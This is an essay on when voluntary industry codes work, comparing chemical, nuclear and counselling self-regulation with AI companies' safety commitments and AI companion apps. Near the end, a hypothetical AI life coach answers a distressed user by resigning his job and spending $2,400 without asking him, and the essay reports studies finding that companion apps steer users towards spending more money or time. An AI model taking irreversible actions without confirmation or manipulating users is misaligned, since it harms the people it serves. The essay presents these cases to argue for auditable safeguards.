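An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Polls found that only people who lived near a plant distinguished between chemical companies, so the whole industry's reputation suffered. In October 1989 its American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning.

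The programme required certain practices but didn't specify the results companies had to achieve. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but they set their own targets. As King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When the study came out in 2000, the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

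King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using reports from 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 firms, for the years 1987 to 1996. For each facility they added up the releases of 246 chemicals and weighted them by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of the same size and type would release in that year. The facility's score was the difference:

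relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A positive score meant that the facility was dirtier than others like it.

The companies that joined were larger and better known than the rest, but they also polluted more than others in their line of business, and membership did not help them catch up. In some of the statistical models, members improved more slowly than non-members. That gap disappeared in models that allowed for lasting differences between firms, so the study is better evidence that the programme did no good than that it did harm. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and fell faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than before. The association could truthfully have advertised the industry-wide fall even though its programme had not sped up its members' progress.

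Members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully. The study also did not measure accidents or injuries to workers.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three problems that any such code faces. A poor performer may join to benefit from the other members' reputation (adverse selection). A member may sign the code and not follow it (moral hazard). A company that hasn't joined may benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding). The chemical association later made its programme stricter. Replying to the research in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry pointed to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification.

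American nuclear power companies had more success with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they set up to police themselves. King and Lenox cite research crediting it with a large reduction in the risk of accidents. The institute had few members to watch and the backing of a government regulator. Twice it gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and the regulator then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that a code probably needs "informed outsiders", who can find out what members are doing and have no reason to protect them.

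### How much does legal pressure help?

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out when a promise to self-regulate was followed by better compliance. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record to begin with.

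The results on surveillance and threats are compatible. Frequent inspection makes any promise riskier to break, while a company that signs a code because a regulator has threatened it may only want to end the threat. Character.AI and OpenAI tightened their rules while facing lawsuits. If chatbot companies behave like companies that run factories, which is far from certain, those rules need closer monitoring than rules a company adopts without such pressure.

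*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) recommends that a regulator who doesn't know which companies are sincere use tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory. The regulator starts by cooperating and continues for as long as the company complies. It punishes the company for cheating, then goes back to cooperating if the company reforms.

Suppose cheating saves a company $1 million this year, but the inspections and penalties that follow cost it $1.5 million next year. The company does better to comply only if it expects to still be in business then. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails when a regulator and a company meet only once and the company cares only about profit. Early online therapy had this problem because many sites soon disappeared.

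The strategy also suits people who are not calculating profits. Braithwaite spent years interviewing managers and watching inspections in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. Nursing home managers often agreed to expensive changes even though the inspectors never prosecuted anyone. Treating such people as criminals would have insulted them and made them less cooperative. But other managers could easily have exploited a regulator that relied only on persuasion. An American official who had worked on price controls in the Second World War estimated that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would probably obey if the 5 per cent faced a credible punishment.

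Ayres and Braithwaite therefore propose a pyramid of responses. Persuasion is at the bottom, where most cases should end, and penalties become harsher and rarer towards the top. They want the top to include measures such as revoking a licence, because some companies will not respond to fines. A regulator can achieve more through persuasion when the final penalty is more severe. Britain's counselling registers and the coaching body ICF can only expel members, which falls well short of revoking a licence.

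*Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) suggests that the success of tit-for-tat depends on the regulator's ability to bring the law into line with what people in the industry think is right. Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation* that a third party, such as a consumer group, should also be involved, because otherwise money will corrupt the relationship between the regulator and the industry.

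One option between voluntary codes and detailed statutes is what Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation. A company writes its own rules, a public authority approves them, and the authority steps in if the company fails to enforce them. Utah's chatbot law partly resembles this model, because a company gains a legal defence if it files its own safety policy with the state. The European Union's AI Act also relies heavily on standards and codes that industry helps to write, while public authorities enforce the law. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that AI companies keep considerable discretion over what their obligations mean in practice.

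### Have AI companies kept their voluntary promises?

The best-studied AI promises concern the general safety of powerful models, not companionship, but some of the same companies made them. In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to accept eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company took steps to protect children. They then looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024.

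The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on securing model weights, the files that make up a trained model. As in the audits of therapists' websites, a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reason not to publish security details. But nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments, so the public could not tell whether a company that scored zero had secured its weights privately or done nothing.

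At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies made a second set of promises, this time to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. By November 2025 eight had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, partly drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which is unsurprising in a young field. It is more worrying that many commitments were too vague to tell whether the company had kept them.

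*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the leading laboratories' voluntary commitments as "failing" on four of six dimensions and "strained" on the other two. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but the reasons behind them also apply to AI companions. A company can revise its own promise at any time, and when one company relaxes its standards, its competitors have a reason to do the same.

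### Five conditions

Customers can also put pressure on companies to comply. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that certification did not guarantee that firms in China followed the standard. Certified firms chose how fully to comply based partly on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers checked and what penalties the firms expected from them.

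Together, the research suggests that a voluntary code is most likely to hold under five conditions:

1. The code covers most of the market, so that careful companies don't lose business to competitors outside it.
2. Outsiders can observe what companies do, as well as what they promise.
3. A breach costs a company more than it saves.
4. An outside party, such as an insurer, payer, employer or app store, relies on compliance and has a reason to check it.
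5. The law is a credible threat if the code fails.

None of these studies tested all five conditions together, so nobody knows how many are enough or whether a strong one can make up for a weak one. The nuclear industry's experience suggests that the threat of law makes several of the others easier to meet.

| Condition | Early online counselling | Licensed telepsychology | Coaching | British counselling registers | AI companions |
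|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers most of the market | No: anyone could open a site | Yes, among psychologists, who need a licence | No: perhaps half of coaches belong to ICF, probably fewer | Partly: joining is optional | No: companies write their own rules |
| Conduct is observable | Partly: websites were public, sessions were not | Partly: sessions are private, but boards can investigate | Barely: most evidence is one person's word | Partly: an authority inspects the register, not the sessions | Largely: anyone can test a chatbot, though not its internal data |
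| Breach is costly | Rarely: at most, loss of a certificate | Yes: loss of a licence | Rarely: an expelled coach can go on coaching | Partly: registers publish expulsions, but the counsellor can continue | Unevenly: lawsuits hurt well-known companies most |
| An outside party relies on it | Barely: clients mostly paid for themselves | Yes: health insurers and public programmes | Partly: some employers ask for credentials | Yes: many employers require registration | Barely: most users choose and pay for themselves |
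| Law is a credible threat | Weakly: states seldom pursued outsiders | Yes: boards have binding rules | Weakly: no licensing law is in prospect | Weakly: ministers have no plans to legislate | Increasingly: some states have laws, and others have sued |

Licensed telepsychology does best because the law supplies most of what a voluntary code lacks, so it is a useful benchmark but not an example of self-regulation succeeding on its own. The British registers show how much a system can achieve without a licensing law when employers care about membership.

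The AI companion market is almost the reverse of coaching, because it has no common code but outsiders can examine its products in detail. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five popular companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi). They followed a script to open an account, use the free features, buy a subscription and cancel it, and recorded what each app sent them after 4 and 25 hours away. All five used designs that steer users towards spending more money or time, at their expense.

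*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) notes that earlier research offered no reproducible method for comparing the safety of companion apps and general chatbots under identical conditions. A voluntary code would need such a method before anyone could say that one signatory complied better than another.

How much of the market a voluntary code covers depends on whether one counts apps or users. Rauh and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of active companion apps rose from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025. A code that bound all of them would be hard to organise. A code that bound only OpenAI and a few other large companies might still cover most of the people who talk to a chatbot about their troubles, but it would miss the small apps, which probably include some of the worst.

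### What is different about AI?

A professional body controls people by deciding who may be a member. It could admit companies that make chatbots and expel those that break its code, but their chatbots would stay on sale. A more useful penalty would be to withdraw approval from a version or feature until it passed a new test. Tying approval to a version or feature also suits products that can change overnight, because a certificate for last month's chatbot may not apply to the current one.

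When a chatbot has many users, both its mistakes and their corrections affect more people. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, so a fault that affected one user in 100,000 would have affected more than 8,000 people a week. OpenAI could also correct the fault for all of them at once, while retraining 8,000 therapists would take years.

Revenue is a harder problem, because a company that earns more when people keep coming back will lose money by following a rule that makes it easier to leave. HiWaifu, for example, plays a full-screen video ad whenever a user opens a chat, and Linky has daily tasks and slot-machine games. Some chemical companies saved money by polluting, but pollution was a byproduct of what they sold. A companion company may be selling the attachment itself, and one that voluntarily weakened it could lose users to a competitor that did not.

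Regulating the companies that supply the underlying models may be easier. ICF has to oversee tens of thousands of coaches, whereas many AI products depend on a model from one of a few suppliers. A supplier could require its business customers to follow a code and cut off those that broke it. Losing access to the model would hurt a business more than expulsion from ICF hurts a coach, because the business's app might stop working.

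Model suppliers can't police companion apps on their own, though. They earn money from those apps, and an app that lost access could switch to a model its developer can download and run. Suppliers also have little control over an app's slot-machine games or cancellation page. Wang and colleagues recommend separate commitments for different parts of the supply chain, which would make sense here. The supplier could answer for how the model responds to a suicidal message, and the app's developer for notifications, payments and memory.

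Conversations with chatbots also leave records, so users can often show exactly what was said, which a coach's client seldom can. But Pergament warned in 1998 that online therapy produced a verbatim transcript that hackers or others could obtain. The sale of Character.AI's chat histories raised the same concern on a far larger scale. Auditors should therefore rely mainly on test accounts and read real conversations only with users' consent.

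### An AI life coach that can send messages and spend money

Suppose a man in Ohio pays $30 a month for an AI life coach and connects it to his e-mail and a payment card. The company advertises that the coach always asks before taking an important step, but when he signs up he ticks a box that lets it act for him. He complains to it about his job every night for six weeks. One night he writes that he can't go on like this, and the coach praises his courage, sends his manager a resignation letter and spends $2,400 on a non-refundable retreat. By morning he regrets both the resignation and the purchase.

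Ohio had no companion or therapy law in September 2026, so he has to look elsewhere for help.

| Where he might turn | What it could do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| His employer | Let him withdraw the resignation | It may be glad to see him go |
| The company | Pay him back and fix the fault | It may point to the box he ticked |
| A coaching body | Very little | ICF refuses complaints about AI coaching with no human coach |
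| Ohio's counselling board | Look into unlicensed counselling | The company sold coaching and has no licence to lose |
| The card issuer | Consider reversing the $2,400 | He gave the coach the card, and the retreat is willing to take him |
| The app store | Refund the subscription or remove the app | Neither gets back his job or the $2,400 |
| The state attorney general or the FTC | Seek penalties, refunds and changes to the product | A case may take years and may not compensate him |
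| A court or arbitrator | Award damages | He must prove fault, and the terms may limit what he can recover |

The quickest remedy is probably a phone call to his manager. If that fails, his best evidence is the advertisement, because the coach broke the company's promise when it resigned for him without asking. An attorney general could call that promise deceptive. Without it, the authorities would have to show that the product was unfair, and his own case would be weaker.

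His private claim may not be worth much. If the company's terms, like BetterHelp's, limited its liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, he could recover at most $60. A court might refuse to enforce that limit, but few lawyers would take the case.

He would also have trouble showing what went wrong. When he wrote that he couldn't go on, he may have meant in his job, or he may have been thinking of suicide. The coach never asked, and no chatbot law in Ohio required it to. The company could say that an adult complained about his job for six weeks and then quit. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) observes that people easily treat gradual or ambiguous harms as the user's own problem rather than the platform's responsibility.

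### What would have changed the outcome?

An auditable code would replace a promise to act responsibly with rules that a tester can check. For this product, it might say:

- The coach must show the user the exact message or payment and get a fresh yes before it acts. A box ticked at sign-up does not count.
- If a message could refer to suicide, the coach must ask about it, offer a crisis number and suspend all other actions until the user has replied.
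- The company must keep a record of each action, the user's permission and the version of the software, and give the user a copy on request.
- After every major update, an independent tester must repeat a set of conversations, using a dummy mailbox and card, and publish the failure rate.

Under the first rule, the man would have seen the letter before it went out. If the coach had sent it anyway, the record would have shown that the man never agreed. These rules also follow Wang and colleagues' advice that commitments should be specific, suit the company's role and allow the public to verify them.

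The tester has to be independent of the companies it tests. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that an industry cannot provide the trusted authority that credible certification needs if only its own members set the standards. An industry group could still pay for accredited laboratories or outside auditors, as long as it did not control their findings. Testing after every update would be expensive for a small company, so the code might require the full set of tests only for products that can act outside the conversation.

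Insurance could give insurers a financial reason to check. An insurer that had to pay for unauthorised purchases might demand the audit results, charge more to cover a coach that could spend large sums, or refuse to cover one that acted without confirmation. Insurance might also leave money for customers if the company failed. However, an insurer is concerned only with losses its client must pay for. If the company's terms limit each claim to $60, the insurer has little reason to care about the $2,400, so insurance would work best alongside a rule that stopped companies from disclaiming such losses. It would do less for someone who had merely become dependent on the coach, because that person would probably never make a claim.

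Companies could also decline to buy insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which deals with the most powerful AI systems, proposes that governments consider requiring it. The insurer could then become the industry's central self-regulatory body, and companies could no longer avoid the rules by going uninsured. Without passing a comprehensive chatbot law, a state could also require insurance for AI agents that spend customers' money.

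App stores could act without waiting for Ohio. A store could require proof of a recent audit and of insurance before it listed any coach or companion that can send messages or make payments. It could suspend an app that failed to meet these requirements, and the company would immediately lose new customers. Stores would be imperfect regulators because they often take a share of what apps earn, and a company can sell its coach through a website instead. The five apps that Rauh and colleagues criticised were all available on Google Play, so a listing is currently weak evidence of careful design. But a store's rule would apply in every state. If a company lied about its audit to get listed, Ohio's attorney general would also have a much simpler case than one about what the coach should have said.
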